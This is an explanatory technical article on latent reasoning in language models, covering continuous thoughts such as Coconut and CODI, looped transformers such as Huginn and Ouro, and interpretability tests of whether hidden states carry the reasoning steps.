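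For example, a model might have to decide whether A leads to D or to E in a graph with the arrows A→B, A→C, C→D and E→B. Each node's embedding has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others.

The first thought starts from A alone. The first layer has already stored each arrow's start and end nodes with it. The second layer scores each arrow by the dot product of the current vector with the embedding of the arrow's start node. A→B and A→C score 1, while C→D and E→B score 0. The layer adds the end nodes of the high-scoring arrows, B and C, to the vector. A final operation removes noise and gives every node in the mixture equal weight, which leaves (A + B + C)/√3.

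For the second thought, the arrows that start at A or C each score 1/√3, or about 0.58, and E→B still scores 0. The layer adds D, and the result is (A + B + C + D)/2. The model then compares this vector with the two candidates by dot product, which is 0.5 for D and 0 for E, so the answer is D.

| Step | Nodes in the vector | Written search that tries B first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A | A |
| 1 | A, B, C | B, a dead end |
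| 2 | A, B, C, D | back to A |
| 3 | no change | C |
| 4 | no change | D |

A written search would also need only two steps if it happened to try C first, but the vector search takes two steps with no guess needed.

The advantage grows with the size of the graph. For a graph with *n* nodes, a model passing vectors needs about *D* steps, while the best known result for written steps with a fixed number of layers is on the order of *n*² steps. Zhu and colleagues note this is only the best known result, and nobody has proved that a shorter written search is impossible. In the example, a model that listed each new node once would have to write only B, C and D.

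The construction also gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction, so the hidden state must have at least as many dimensions as there are tokens. Real models have far fewer dimensions than tokens. QwQ-32B has 151,643 tokens and 5,120 dimensions, about 30 tokens per dimension, so its token embeddings must overlap, and a mixture of many of them would be harder to separate.

### Do trained models search this way?

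Training may not find the weights that a theorem proves exist. Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on ProsQA questions that take three or four steps. Its accuracy was almost perfect with continuous thoughts, compared with about 75% with written steps. A 12-layer model that wrote its steps reached only 83%. The continuous thoughts were closer to the embeddings of reachable nodes than to those of other nodes, as the theoretical construction predicts. But they were closest to nodes on the correct path, so they weighted the reachable nodes less evenly than the construction does.

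The training examples had shown only the correct path. When the researchers instead trained the model at each stage on a random node at the right distance from the start, it learned a similar search. A follow-up, *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), analyses how training on the same type of graph problem produces these mixtures.

Tests on pretrained language models have been much less encouraging. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) reports that models given Soft Thinking mixtures rely mainly on the most probable token. Adding randomness to the mixtures improved results on eight benchmarks. Ordinary sampling also picks tokens at random, so this improvement is not evidence that a model follows several paths at once.

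Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, tested all three situations: models without extra training, fine-tuned models and models trained from scratch. In QwQ-32B, they replaced a Soft Thinking mixture with its most probable token and compared the hidden states that each produced. The average cosine similarity was 0.996, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The replacement changed little because the mixtures were only about as uncertain as a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 96% and 4%. When the probability was more evenly spread, it was often divided between prepositions or punctuation marks, such as "(" and "{", rather than between different lines of reasoning.

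Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also gave a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B, mixtures in which several random tokens had equal weight. In the last layers, its predictions still narrowed sharply towards a single token. The same network with random weights did not do this, so the cause seems to be pretraining on text, which rewards a model for committing to one next word.

The results for fine-tuned models were no better. In a GPT-2 model fine-tuned with Coconut's method, the final answer to a ProsQA question was already the leading candidate at the start of the thoughts and remained so throughout. A step-by-step search would have moved through the intermediate categories first, as the model that wrote its steps did. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model had found a shortcut from the question to the answer. This also raises the question of whether the model needs its thoughts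 at all.

Models trained from scratch did show superposition, but only when they were shallow. With two or four layers, the thoughts gave most weight to the correct next node and a substantial share to its neighbours. With 8 or 12 layers, this pattern disappeared and accuracy fell from about 95% to 81% and 62% respectively. Deeper networks apparently have enough capacity to learn shortcuts, even when these work less well. These results suggest that superposition won't necessarily appear by itself as models grow.

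Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) re-examined the original ProsQA evidence in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. They repeated Coconut's training with learned filler tokens in place of continuous thoughts, so no hidden state was fed back as input. This model showed the same gradual narrowing towards the correct branch. The pattern reversed in another version that kept the continuous thoughts but sometimes mixed up the training stages. The search-like pattern therefore seems to depend more on the order of training than on passing vectors back, and it is not evidence that continuous thoughts have a special ability. The model may still search in parallel, since a 12-layer network could explore several branches within its layers with or without continuous thoughts.

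Small networks can learn to use superposition to solve graph problems, but there is little evidence that pretrained language models do this when they receive mixtures of tokens or learn to feed their hidden states back in as input.

### How much does a vector carry?

Another argument for continuous thoughts is that a hidden state has room for more information than a token. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, by Zhu and colleagues (a different group from the one that proved the theorem), compares the two. Choosing one of *V* tokens conveys at most log<sub>2</sub> *V* bits, which is 15 for a vocabulary of 32,768 and 17.2 for QwQ's 151,643. A hidden state with 2,560 numbers of 16 bits each has 40,960 bits, about 2,700 times as many as a 15-bit token.

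This ratio compares the largest messages the two channels could carry, which may be very different from what a model sends. In the graph problem, the most useful message is the set of nodes reached so far. An average ProsQA graph has 23 nodes, so 23 bits are enough to describe the set, one per node. Naming a single node takes log<sub>2</sub> 23, or about 4.5 bits. Even if superposition worked perfectly, the vector would carry about five times as much useful information as the token, not 2,700 times.

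The rest of the network also has to respond differently to different messages. This calculation counts two hidden states as different messages even if they differ only in the last bit of one number, but the model will almost certainly respond to both in the same way. Aswal and colleagues found that continuous thoughts often influence a model's predictions mainly through a few directions of the hidden state.

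The 15 bits for a token are also a maximum. When a model is nearly certain of the next word, writing it down adds very little information. At the uncertainty Rizvi-Martel and colleagues measured in QwQ's mixtures, a token drawn at random would add about 0.26 bits on average.

The GSM8k results show how little capacity can matter. Coconut got fewer answers right than a model that wrote out its solutions, even though Coconut's six thoughts could hold nearly 190 times as many bits. Hidden states in the standard small GPT-2 have 768 numbers, so at 16 bits per number, six thoughts could hold 73,728 bits. The 25 tokens of the written solution could hold about 390.

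The comparison also leaves out attention. Later positions can still attend to the hidden state that produced a written token, so writing restricts only the information passed from the last layer back to the first. That restriction may still be serious, for example when an intermediate result is a shade of colour or a position in space. But a convincing case would need a task in which a model can be shown to use information that it could not have written down in a few words.

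### Scaling up

The methods that train continuous thoughts have mostly been tried on small models. Hao and colleagues also applied Coconut to two larger ones. Compared with answering immediately, it raised accuracy on GSM8k from 26.0% to 31.7% for Llama 3.2 3B, but only from 42.2% to 43.6% for Llama 3 8B. GPT-2's accuracy had doubled. The researchers suspect that larger models adapt less easily because they have had much more training on language. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (February 2026) reproduced both Coconut and CODI on Qwen3-4B. Soft Thinking runs on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, but it avoids the difficulty by not training the vectors.

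These experiments do not show whether continuous thoughts can match written reasoning in models as large as the ones companies sell. Hao and colleagues think that beating written reasoning on all kinds of tasks will probably require pretraining models to reason in vectors, not just fine-tuning them afterward. That would be expensive because of how transformers learn.

### Why training is hard

When a model trains on a written solution, all the tokens are known in advance. It can process 1,000 tokens in one pass, predicting each from the ones before it, because no prediction has to wait for another. Continuous thoughts don't exist until the model computes them, and each depends on the one before. Coconut therefore needs *n* + 1 passes in sequence for *n* thoughts, so six thoughts take seven passes and 1,000 thoughts would take 1,001. Storing earlier results avoids repeating work, but the passes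 still have to wait for one another. (Repeating layers within each token is sequential too, but a model built that way can still process all the tokens of a known text side by side.)

The second obstacle is that the model has no example vectors to imitate. People have written millions of worked solutions, but nobody knows what the right vector for "2 ÷ 0.5 = 4" would be. A model could in principle discover good vectors by training only on questions and answers, but when Hao and colleagues trained Coconut this way, it scored 14.4% on GSM8k, slightly below the model that answered immediately. Coconut's stages and CODI's teacher both avoid this problem by using written solutions as guidance. Both methods therefore depend on the written reasoning they are supposed to replace, and it is hard to see how either would teach a model a kind of reasoning that nobody has written down.

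Long chains are also harder to train. CODI's training signal comes mainly from the end of the chain, so a correction to the first thought has to pass back through all the others. Shen and colleagues warn that this could become a bigger problem when a task needs more than six thoughts. Coconut was already unstable and slightly less accurate when it replaced each written step with three thoughts instead of two.

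Reinforcement learning might remove the need for written examples. It rewards a model for correct answers and lets it find its own way of reaching them, which is how many current models learned to write long chains of thought. But it works by trying different chains and reinforcing the successful ones, and CODI produces the same thoughts every time it sees a question. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) creates variety by adding random noise to mixtures like those in Soft Thinking. It notes that such mixtures are limited in what they can express, and that reasoning may degrade or become repetitive when a mixture is unfamiliar to the model. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues cite another method, by Butt and others, that trained continuous chains with reinforcement learning and performed about as well as written reasoning on maths benchmarks. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues have not yet tested whether that method's vectors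 hold several paths at once.

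## How does a model reason by repeating its own layers?

Continuous thoughts are slow to train because each one must be computed after the one before it. A looped model, which passes every token through some of the same layers several times before predicting the next token, avoids this delay. It can also learn from ordinary text, without worked solutions to imitate.

### Counting the steps

In a common design, an entry block turns the tokens into hidden states, a shared block runs several times, and an exit block turns the final state into a prediction. Designers loop the middle layers because these seem largely interchangeable in ordinary transformers, while the first and last layers do more distinctive work. *Loop as a Bridge* (2026) describes a method for converting an existing language model into a looped one by looping only its middle layers.

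Suppose a model has four layers and runs the second and third three times. Each token goes through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, which makes eight steps. In general,

depth = entry layers + *r* × shared layers + exit layers,

where *r* is the number of loops, so here the depth is 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 = 8. The weights take up as much memory as those of a four-layer model, but each token costs as much computation as in an eight-layer one.

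### Within a token or between tokens

Coconut and looped models both reuse a vector, but Coconut feeds it in at the next position, while a looped model sends it back to the start of the shared block at the same position. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) groups Coconut with written chains of thought because both compute more by adding positions. It treats repeating layers, which adds no positions, as a separate kind of method.

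This matters when a problem needs more steps than the loops provide. Suppose our four-layer model faces a problem with 20 dependent steps. It has to write a token after eight of them because, as in a transformer without loops, a result from the last step can get back to the first only as text. Coconut passes the result on as a vector, so it can continue for 20 steps or 2,000 without writing anything. If the number of loops is fixed, then, a model can eliminate written steps only by passing vectors between positions.

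More loops can postpone the need to write. Nine loops would give the model 1 + 9 × 2 + 1 = 20 steps, enough for this problem. But if the model was trained with three loops, it is far from certain to work well with nine.

### Huginn

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped model called Huginn. It has 3.5 billion parameters and learned from about 800 billion tokens of web text, scientific writing, code and other material. Its eight layers are split into two for entry, four shared and two for exit. With 32 loops, this gives 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 steps. The model computes

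*e* = *P*(*x*), *s<sub>i</sub>* = *R*(*e*, *s*<sub>*i*−1</sub>), *p* = *C*(*s<sub>r</sub>*),

where *P*, *R* and *C* are the entry, shared and exit blocks, *x* is the text and *p* is the prediction. The starting state *s*<sub>0</sub> is random noise. Each loop receives *e* again, so the information in the question stays available however long the model runs. The number of loops varied randomly during training, with an average of 32, so that the model would work at many depths.

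A model that can loop doesn't necessarily learn to benefit from looping. In one failed training run, the model's hidden states for all the tokens in a text became practically identical. In another, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, and its predictions were no better after 32 loops than after one.

In the successful run, the model's accuracy rose with the number of loops, and it levelled off sooner on easier tests.

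| Huginn's accuracy (%) | 1 loop | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 loops | 32 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science facts) | 47.1 | 84.8 | 91.5 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 34.9 | 57.2 | 66.1 | 68.4 | 69.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder questions) | 24.1 | 23.0 | 32.5 | 34.4 | 38.2 |

These gains overstate how much looping helps, because a model trained with about 32 loops performs poorly with one. After 180 billion training tokens, the looped model scored 34.0% on ARC-Easy with one loop and 53.6% with 32, a gain of about 20 points. Geiping and colleagues also trained a version that never looped, which scored 46.4% at the same stage, only about 7 points below the looped model's score with 32 loops.

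The advantage was larger on GSM8K's school maths problems (10.2% compared with 2.2%). By the end of training, Huginn scored 42.1% on them with 32 loops and 0% with one. But Huginn wrote out its reasoning in this test, so the result shows that loops improve written reasoning but doesn't show that they can replace it.

The non-looped version also used far less computation per token. Geiping and colleagues estimate that training Huginn took nearly as much computation as training an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model. But on most standard tests, Huginn did about as well as OLMo-7B, an early open model with 7 billion parameters.

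### Ouro

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two models called Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, on 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as were used for Huginn. The models have no separate entry or exit blocks. They run their whole stack of 24 or 48 layers four times, for a total of 96 or 192 steps. The researchers started with eight loops but reduced this to four when training became unstable.

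They also fine-tuned "Thinking" versions that write a long chain of thought and run the loops for every token in it. The table shows the effect of changing the number of loops after training.

| Accuracy (%) by number of loops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B, MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 41.2 | 60.4 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| Ouro 2.6B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 19.0 | 68.6 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.2 | 39.3 |
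| Ouro 2.6B Thinking, AIME 2024 | 3.0 | 52.0 | 70.3 | 64.7 | 57.0 | 56.3 | 39.0 |

With four loops, the smaller base model roughly matched Qwen3-4B, an ordinary model with 4 billion parameters, and the larger one matched or beat the 8-billion-parameter version on several reasoning tests. Looping saves memory but not computation, since running 2.6 billion parameters four times takes about as many operations as running 10 billion once. The Qwen models also learned from different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of looping.

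Both systems are small by commercial standards. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) discusses rumours that GPT-6 Astra is looped too.

### More steps but no more stored facts

To find out where Ouro's advantage came from, Zhu and colleagues trained small models on artificial data. In one experiment, the models memorised invented biographies with details such as a birth date, university and employer. Models with and without loops both stored about 2 bits per parameter, so repeating the layers did not let a model store more facts.

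In another experiment, models had to work out nested sums and products modulo 23 (keeping only the remainder after division by 23) without writing any intermediate results. Each number in the table is a model's accuracy on the longest expressions it trained on.

| Layers and loops | Steps | Length 10 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, run once | 3 | 75.4% | 29.8% | 11.0% |
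| 12 layers, run once | 12 | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |
| 6 layers, run twice | 12 | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
| 3 layers, run four times | 12 | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 2 layers, run six times | 12 | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |

The three-layer model with four loops beat the 12-layer model on the longest expressions, though both take the same number of steps. Zhu and colleagues suspect that looping makes the task easier to learn. A 12-layer model may have to learn multiplication separately in several layers, while a looped model can learn it once and reuse it. By the same reasoning, looping would help with questions that combine several facts, because the model can look up a second fact in the same layers that supplied the first. In their tests, looped models did learn three-hop questions, which combine three facts, from fewer examples than models without loops.

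This advantage does not extend to predicting text in general. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models with one, two, four or eight loops. They kept the depth at 20 steps, so more loops meant fewer distinct layers. A looped model predicted text about as well as an ordinary model with

*N*<sub>once</sub> + *r*<sup>0.46</sup> × *N*<sub>rec</sub>

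parameters, where *N*<sub>once</sub> counts the parameters it uses once and *N*<sub>rec</sub> those in the loop. If each loop were worth as much as a new block, the exponent would be 1, and if repetition added nothing, it would be 0. Four loops multiply the value of the shared block by 4<sup>0.46</sup>, or about 1.9, but its cost by 4. A looped model with 410 million parameters therefore performed like an ordinary one with 580 million, while costing as much to train as one with a billion.

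The exponent fell to 0.38 when training corrected only the last few loops, a shortcut that Huginn also used to save memory. It rose to 0.65 when the model carried several parallel states from loop to loop.

Knowing facts helps a model predict text, so an average over all text may hide a benefit for reasoning. Schwethelm and colleagues report that in earlier comparisons with equal compute, looped models did worse on factual knowledge but as well or better on reasoning tests. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) looped a four-layer model up to 12 times and found that accuracy grew with the logarithm of depth, so going from one loop to two helped about as much as going from six to twelve. On simple reasoning tasks, accuracy rose 1.19 times as fast when the extra depth came from loops as when it came from new layers.

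A theorem in the Ouro paper suggests how a model might do a lot of reasoning in a few loops. It concerns the graph problem from the previous section, where continuous thoughts extended the search by one arrow at a time. A looped model can instead update every pair of nodes at once. If A reaches C within four arrows and C reaches F within four, then A reaches F within eight. Each loop doubles the distance covered, so ten loops are enough for paths of about 1,000 arrows. The proof assumes that the hidden state grows with the graph and that every position can attend to every other, so it doesn't apply directly to Ouro, where positions can't attend to later ones.

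### When to stop looping

Some tokens are much easier to predict than others, so running every loop for every token wastes computation. Huginn can stop early without being trained to. After each loop, the researchers measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new prediction and the previous one, and stop when it falls below 0.0005. Stopping early lowered the score on a benchmark of conversations only from 5.63 to 5.56.

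This rule detects when a prediction has stopped changing, which may not mean the problem is solved, because a prediction can settle on a wrong answer. Huginn needed about 3.5 more loops per token on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school maths, although extra loops had seemed to help most with maths.

Ouro has a small network called an exit gate. After loop *t* it gives a probability λ<sub>*t*</sub> of stopping there. The chance of having stopped by loop *n* is

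1 − (1 − λ<sub>1</sub>)(1 − λ<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − λ<sub>*n*</sub>),

and the model stops as soon as this passes a chosen threshold. If the gate gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, for example, the totals are 0.10, 0.37 and 0.75. A threshold of 0.7 would stop the model after the third loop, and a threshold of 0.3 after the second.

By default, such a gate tends to choose the last loop every time, because later loops usually predict better. The more the gate favours them, the more training they get and the better they become. Zhu and colleagues counter this by rewarding the gate for spreading its choices across loops. In a second stage, they freeze the rest of the model and train the gate to continue only while another loop noticeably improves the prediction. Ouro then scored about 66% on MMLU with an average of 2.5 loops, compared with about 67% with all four loops. A simpler rule, which ends the looping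 once the hidden state has almost stopped changing, scored within one or two points of the trained gate.

### Beyond the trained number of loops

If loops work like thinking time, a model should solve harder problems by running more loops than it did in training. Ouro can't do this reliably. Its base models lost a few points between four and eight loops, while the larger Thinking model lost almost half its score on OlympiadBench. Huginn, which was trained with varying numbers of loops, does better. A version with averaged weights scored 47.2% on GSM8K with 64 loops, twice the training average.

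How the hidden state changes from loop to loop seems to explain much of the difference. In some looped models it approaches a fixed point, a state that another loop leaves unchanged. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that these models repeat the same stages of processing when run for more loops, while in others the stages drift and performance gets worse. According to *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026), a fixed point must attract nearby states. It must also depend on the input, because otherwise the model would end up in the same state whatever the question, and it should persist when the weights change slightly.

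Once a model's state has settled at a fixed point, further loops do no harm but add nothing. They can help only with problems on which the state takes longer to settle. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) gives some evidence from binary addition that this can work. Ordinary transformers failed soon after the numbers became longer than those in training, while the best looped models stayed accurate on much longer ones. But other looped models with the same design failed almost at once. Changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data produced similar differences, so success depended partly on chance.

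### Solving puzzles without language

Small puzzle-solving networks show what repeated layers can do without language. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from the Singapore company Sapient, has 27 million parameters, split between a slow module for planning and a fast one for details. Its developers reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1, which tests whether a system can find the rule behind grid patterns. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model, which scored 45% with two layers and 7 million parameters. Most language models scored lower at the time, though GPT-6 Astra has since reached 92% without written reasoning.

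The Tiny Recursive Model keeps a draft answer and a separate hidden state. It updates the hidden state several times using the puzzle and the draft, then uses the updated state to improve the draft (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). It repeats this cycle up to 16 times.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI test, investigated HRM in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The model scored 32% on hidden tasks. Replacing its two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score by only about 5 points, so the hierarchy contributed little. The outer loop, which feeds the model's output back for another attempt, mattered much more. Allowing two attempts instead of one raised the score by 13 points, and allowing eight doubled it.

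But most of this benefit came from looping during training. A model that trained with up to 16 attempts and used only one on the test still scored over 15 points more than a model that trained with one. Repetition evidently helped the network learn the rules, and applying them took much less repetition.

HRM also trained on the worked examples that come with each test task. When ARC Prize removed all the other training tasks, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. The network identifies each puzzle by a code it has seen in training, so it can't attempt a new puzzle without more training. Its ARC score is therefore weak evidence of general reasoning.

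Results on sudoku and mazes are better evidence that depth itself matters. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that recursive models did far better on these puzzles than a network without recurrence, even though that network was competitive on ARC-AGI-1. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026), a combination of changes to HRM raised its accuracy on very hard sudokus from 54.5% to 96.9%. Each deduction in a sudoku can depend on many earlier ones, and these networks can't record those steps in words.

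### Loops in place of written steps

A looped language model can also reason without written steps if it has blank positions to compute in. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, put 150 of these between the question and the answer, in six blocks of 25. Their method, LOTUS, runs the whole model six times, processing all the blank positions in parallel each time, and then writes the answer. Coconut instead finishes each position before starting the next.

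Training pushes each block's final states towards the tokens of one step in a written solution. The researchers compared LOTUS with ordinary written reasoning, using Llama 3.2 3B and two versions of GSM8K's solutions.

| | Accuracy | Time spent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Short equations, written | 71.5% | 339 ms |
| Short equations, LOTUS | 70.0% | 133 ms |
| Full sentences, written | 68.4% | 964 ms |
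| Full sentences, LOTUS | 68.1% | 141 ms |

The same model scored 38.3% when it had to answer immediately, and CODI, which passes vectors from position to position, reached 60.8%. On three other sets of maths problems, LOTUS averaged 63.9%, slightly above the 62.1% for written equations. LOTUS's accuracy rose from 22.7% with one loop to 63.5% with four and 70.0% with six, then fell to 69.3% with seven.

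When Fan and colleagues trained the model only on the final answers, it still scored 63.3%, so the blank positions and loops account for most of the improvement over answering immediately. Training on written solutions accounts for the rest. When the model is also trained on written solutions, its final states can largely be decoded into the steps of a solution, so its reasoning is not necessarily less word-like just because it no longer writes the steps out.

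Six blocks are enough for 99% of GSM8K's solutions, but the experiment doesn't show whether the method would work for reasoning that takes hundreds of steps. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that loops can replace much longer stretches of a chain. If a model runs ten steps for every token it writes, a chain of 120 steps needs only 12 tokens. The computation is then harder to learn, because the written tokens show only every tenth state and the model has to discover the nine in between for itself.

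## Do the hidden states of latent reasoning models carry the reasoning?

Continuous thoughts are the hidden states that a model such as Coconut or CODI feeds back to itself instead of writing out steps. In June 2026, two groups published nearly opposite views of them. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) described them as steerable "reasoning blueprints". Aswal and colleagues warned that readable patterns in such states don't explain how a model reaches its answer. Part of the disagreement comes from treating tests of different questions as if they were tests of the same one.

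Take a problem from the GSM8K maths set. Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. If a model answers 70 after six continuous thoughts, a researcher can check:

- whether the model still answers 70 without the thoughts
- whether the thoughts contain 30 and 40 in a form that someone can decode
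- whether the answer becomes 80 when the researcher changes the 40 to 50.

The results can disagree. A thought might contain a 40 that has no effect on the answer, or the model might use its thoughts when it has them and compute the answer another way when it doesn't. Only the answer changing from 70 to 80 would show that the 40 is used as a step in the calculation.

### Removing the thoughts

The simplest test is to cut the reasoning short. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B with both Coconut and CODI. They used school maths problems and two logic tasks, ProntoQA and ProsQA, and made each model answer after zero to six thoughts. In a problem about pails of water, one model answered 85 after no thoughts or one, 55 after two, 165 after three, and 55 after four or more.

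On the logic tasks, the latent reasoning models rarely needed any of their latent thoughts to reach their final answers, while models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of it. This adds to the evidence that Coconut's success on ProsQA doesn't depend on searching through branches in its latent thoughts.

On maths, every model needed at least some of its thoughts. Aswal and colleagues found the same contrast when they removed all the thoughts from models based on GPT-2.

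| Accuracy of GPT-2 (%) | ProsQA | ProsQA, thoughts removed | GSM8K | GSM8K, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Coconut's stages, with learned filler tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut with its stages mixed up | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |

Coconut's fall from 35.7% to 7.7% when its thoughts are removed is weaker evidence than it looks that it solves maths problems in those thoughts. GPT-2 scores about 17% when it is trained to answer immediately, without any thoughts. Coconut does worse than that without its thoughts, so part of the drop evidently comes from putting the model in a situation it hasn't learned to handle.

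The last row is stranger, because that model improved when its thoughts were removed. Its mixed training probably included examples from the first stage, in which the model writes out every step. Without thoughts, it may have gone back to writing out its steps, which would explain why its 39.1% is close to the 41.9% of a model that always does so.

A fairer comparison uses one model that has learned to answer immediately, with written steps, or with continuous thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained 12 such models, following a method from Cywiński and others. On the logic tasks, using continuous thoughts changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points compared with answering immediately. On maths, continuous thoughts raised accuracy by 5.9 points for CODI on GPT-2 and 0.9 for Coconut on Llama, but lowered it by 0.3 points for Coconut on GPT-2 and 2.4 for CODI on Llama. Maths accuracy was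 3.5 to 29.3 points higher with written steps than with continuous thoughts.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that latent reasoning's advantage over immediate answers on the logic tasks comes from training rather than extra computation. Their maths results mostly support this, although training one network in three modes may have weakened its use of thoughts. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) similarly attributes a chess model's performance more to its weights than to its thoughts. So a trained model can depend heavily on its thoughts even when a similar network could learn to do about as well without them.

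### Looking for the expected steps

Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded each thought by listing the ten tokens it most resembles. For Carmen's problem, the tokens decoded from GPT-2 trained with Coconut almost gave the written solution, in the right order. The first hidden state's candidates included 3 and 10, and the second's top candidate was 30. The fourth's candidates included 5 and 8, and the fifth's top candidate was 40. The candidates for the seventh, which follows the last thought, included 70.

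They checked for such solutions automatically with a backtracking search. The search starts from the last equation, 30 + 40 = 70, and looks for 70 among the ten candidates at the answer. It then looks for 30 and 40 in earlier hidden states, and for the numbers that produced each of them in still earlier states. If it can't find a number, it goes back and tries another position. It ignores plus and multiplication signs because they rarely appear among the candidates. It counts a solution only if it finds every step.

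The results depend on how strict the search is. For problems that Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly, the search found the standard solution 54% of the time. Accepting other valid solutions raised this to 65%, and also letting numbers come straight from the question raised it to 93%. With these looser rules, Dilgren and Wiegreffe recovered a solution for 71% to 93% of the GPT-2 models' correct answers and 24% to 36% of their incorrect ones. The lowest rate for the Llama models' correct answers was 65%. When numbers could not come from the question, the rate fell to between 8% and 17% for every model except Coconut on GPT-2, because the other models' thoughts contained mostly results, not the numbers used to compute them.

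A search with ten candidates per state could find a solution by chance. To estimate how often this happens, Dilgren and Wiegreffe also searched for five solutions taken from other problems with the same number of steps. They found at least one of the five only 2% to 8% of the time. They conclude that the models usually solve these problems by the expected steps and not by some unfamiliar method.

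But the search is also more likely to succeed when the model answers correctly, because the final number is then automatically among the ten candidates. When the model was wrong, the right answer was among them only 46.5% to 56% of the time, so the search failed on about half of these problems before it examined any thoughts. In the rest, it must have found the expected solution between 43% and 77% of the time. Much of the gap between correct and incorrect answers may therefore come from the last number rather than the thoughts. Solutions from other problems presumably fail for the same reason, since they usually end in a different number. A harder control would be a false solution that reaches the right answer, such as 25 + 45 = 70.

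A second method, forward chaining, works without a known solution. It treats the highest-ranked whole number in each state as the result of a calculation and lists the calculations that could have produced it. It then tests each candidate by changing the question. If the 40 stands for 5 × 8, it should become 45 when Carmen solves 9 sudokus instead of 8. Each step gets three such tests.

On 460 suitable problems, the method found a complete chain of steps for 93% of the correct answers from Coconut on GPT-2 when each step had to pass one test, and for 67% when each had to pass all three. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for incorrect answers. It was also up to 49 points lower for Coconut on Llama than on GPT-2, so the method recovered less of the larger model's working from its latent thoughts.

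This is better evidence than a match with a known solution, because the decoded number has to change with the question. It still doesn't show that the thought affects the answer, since the model could compute 45 elsewhere and leave a copy in the thought. Dilgren and Wiegreffe accept this limit and do not claim that the model uses the chains they find.

Aswal and colleagues' model with filler tokens never feeds a hidden state back, yet its states contained the expected intermediate results more often than CODI's did. Earlier work had found that CODI seems to alternate between storing numbers and computing with them, and Aswal and colleagues saw a similar alternation in GPT-2 models trained with Coconut or trained simply to write their steps. In every model, later thoughts matched the steps expected at their positions much less well than earlier ones did. Finding a 40 in a hidden state therefore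 suggests that the network computed it, but not that feeding thoughts back made the calculation possible.

The model may also have other ways to reach the answer. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) summarises studies of CODI that suggest this. Liang and Pan found intermediate results in the latent thoughts on some multi-step tasks, but signs of shortcuts when the chain was longer. Li and others found that information passes through the thoughts, but that the model also copies some inputs without routing them through the thoughts.

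### Changing the thoughts

Chang and colleagues worked with larger models (Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B). They found that a simple linear map could turn continuous thoughts into good approximations of the hidden states at the ends of written steps. They also trained a function whose value would fall from each thought to the next, and it did so in 99% of chains. These results are less informative than their interventions, because neither shows that the model uses the thoughts. A function could also achieve the second result just by recognising a thought's place in the chain.

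| Change | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all the thoughts | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first thought | 8.7% |
| Turn an early thought towards a vector that supports the answer | 21.5% |
| Move an early thought in the direction that makes the correct answer more likely | 24.1% |
| Replace all the thoughts with those from another problem | 2.5% |
| Replace the written steps with those from another problem | 95.0% |

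The replacement results are hard to reconcile with a "blueprint". A plan for the wrong problem should do at least as much damage as no plan, but transplanting one changed only one answer in 40. Chang and colleagues call this an effective transfer of plans because 48.3% of the transplants moved the model toward the other problem's answer. But random small shifts would do so about half the time, and the average change in the target answer's log-probability was only −0.05.

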